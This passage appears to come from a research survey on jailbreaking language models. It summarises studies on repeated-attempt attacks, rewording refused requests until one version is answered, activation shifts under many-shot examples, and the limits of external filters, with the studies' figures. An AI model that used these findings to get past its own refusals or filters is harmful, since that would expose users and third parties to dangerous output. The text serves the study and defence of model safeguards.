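Some jailbreaks succeed through repetition. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting one, even if every attempt starts from an empty context, so that no evidence accumulates. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) models this kind of attack and finds that success doesn't follow a fixed power law as attempts increase. It also shows that the measured rate depends on the automated judge. In a human check of one small model's answers, 14% of those that one judge had counted as jailbreaks were harmful, compared with 79% for another judge.

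Small changes of wording can also turn a refusal into an answer, although they add almost no information about who is speaking. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) tested two GPT-4-series models on reworded versions of requests they had refused. The models refused over 94% of the time, but about a third of the original requests were answered in at least one version. Repeated attempts may explain part of this. If each version had an independent 6% chance of being answered, about a third of requests would be answered at least once in seven versions.

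A model may also mistake a harmful request for a harmless one and answer it while still acting as the usual assistant. This might contribute even to jailbreaks that use long runs of examples. Chen and colleagues found that, as examples accumulated, two small models' activations for the same harmful request moved towards those for harmless requests. The models could have been interpreting the request differently rather than imitating a different persona.

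A filter outside the model can help with all of these failures, because it checks the request or the answer whatever persona the model has adopted. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity uses. But Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that a filter that can examine only a limited number of a model's answers will sometimes let a harmful one through. Their argument applies to filters that must choose one of the model's own answers, since a filter could otherwise avoid harm by always substituting a refusal, which would make it useless.

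In experiments by Dutt and colleagues, one filter reduced a 120-billion-parameter model's rate of apparently harmful answers from 24% with one query to 12% with 16 and 9% with 64. They interpret such results as showing that the rate would level off above zero, but it was still falling, and they identified harm mainly by keywords and signs of refusal.

Results for more recent models show stronger protection. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Three other models checked each apparent success. Both Claude models resisted most of the attacks, but some succeeded.
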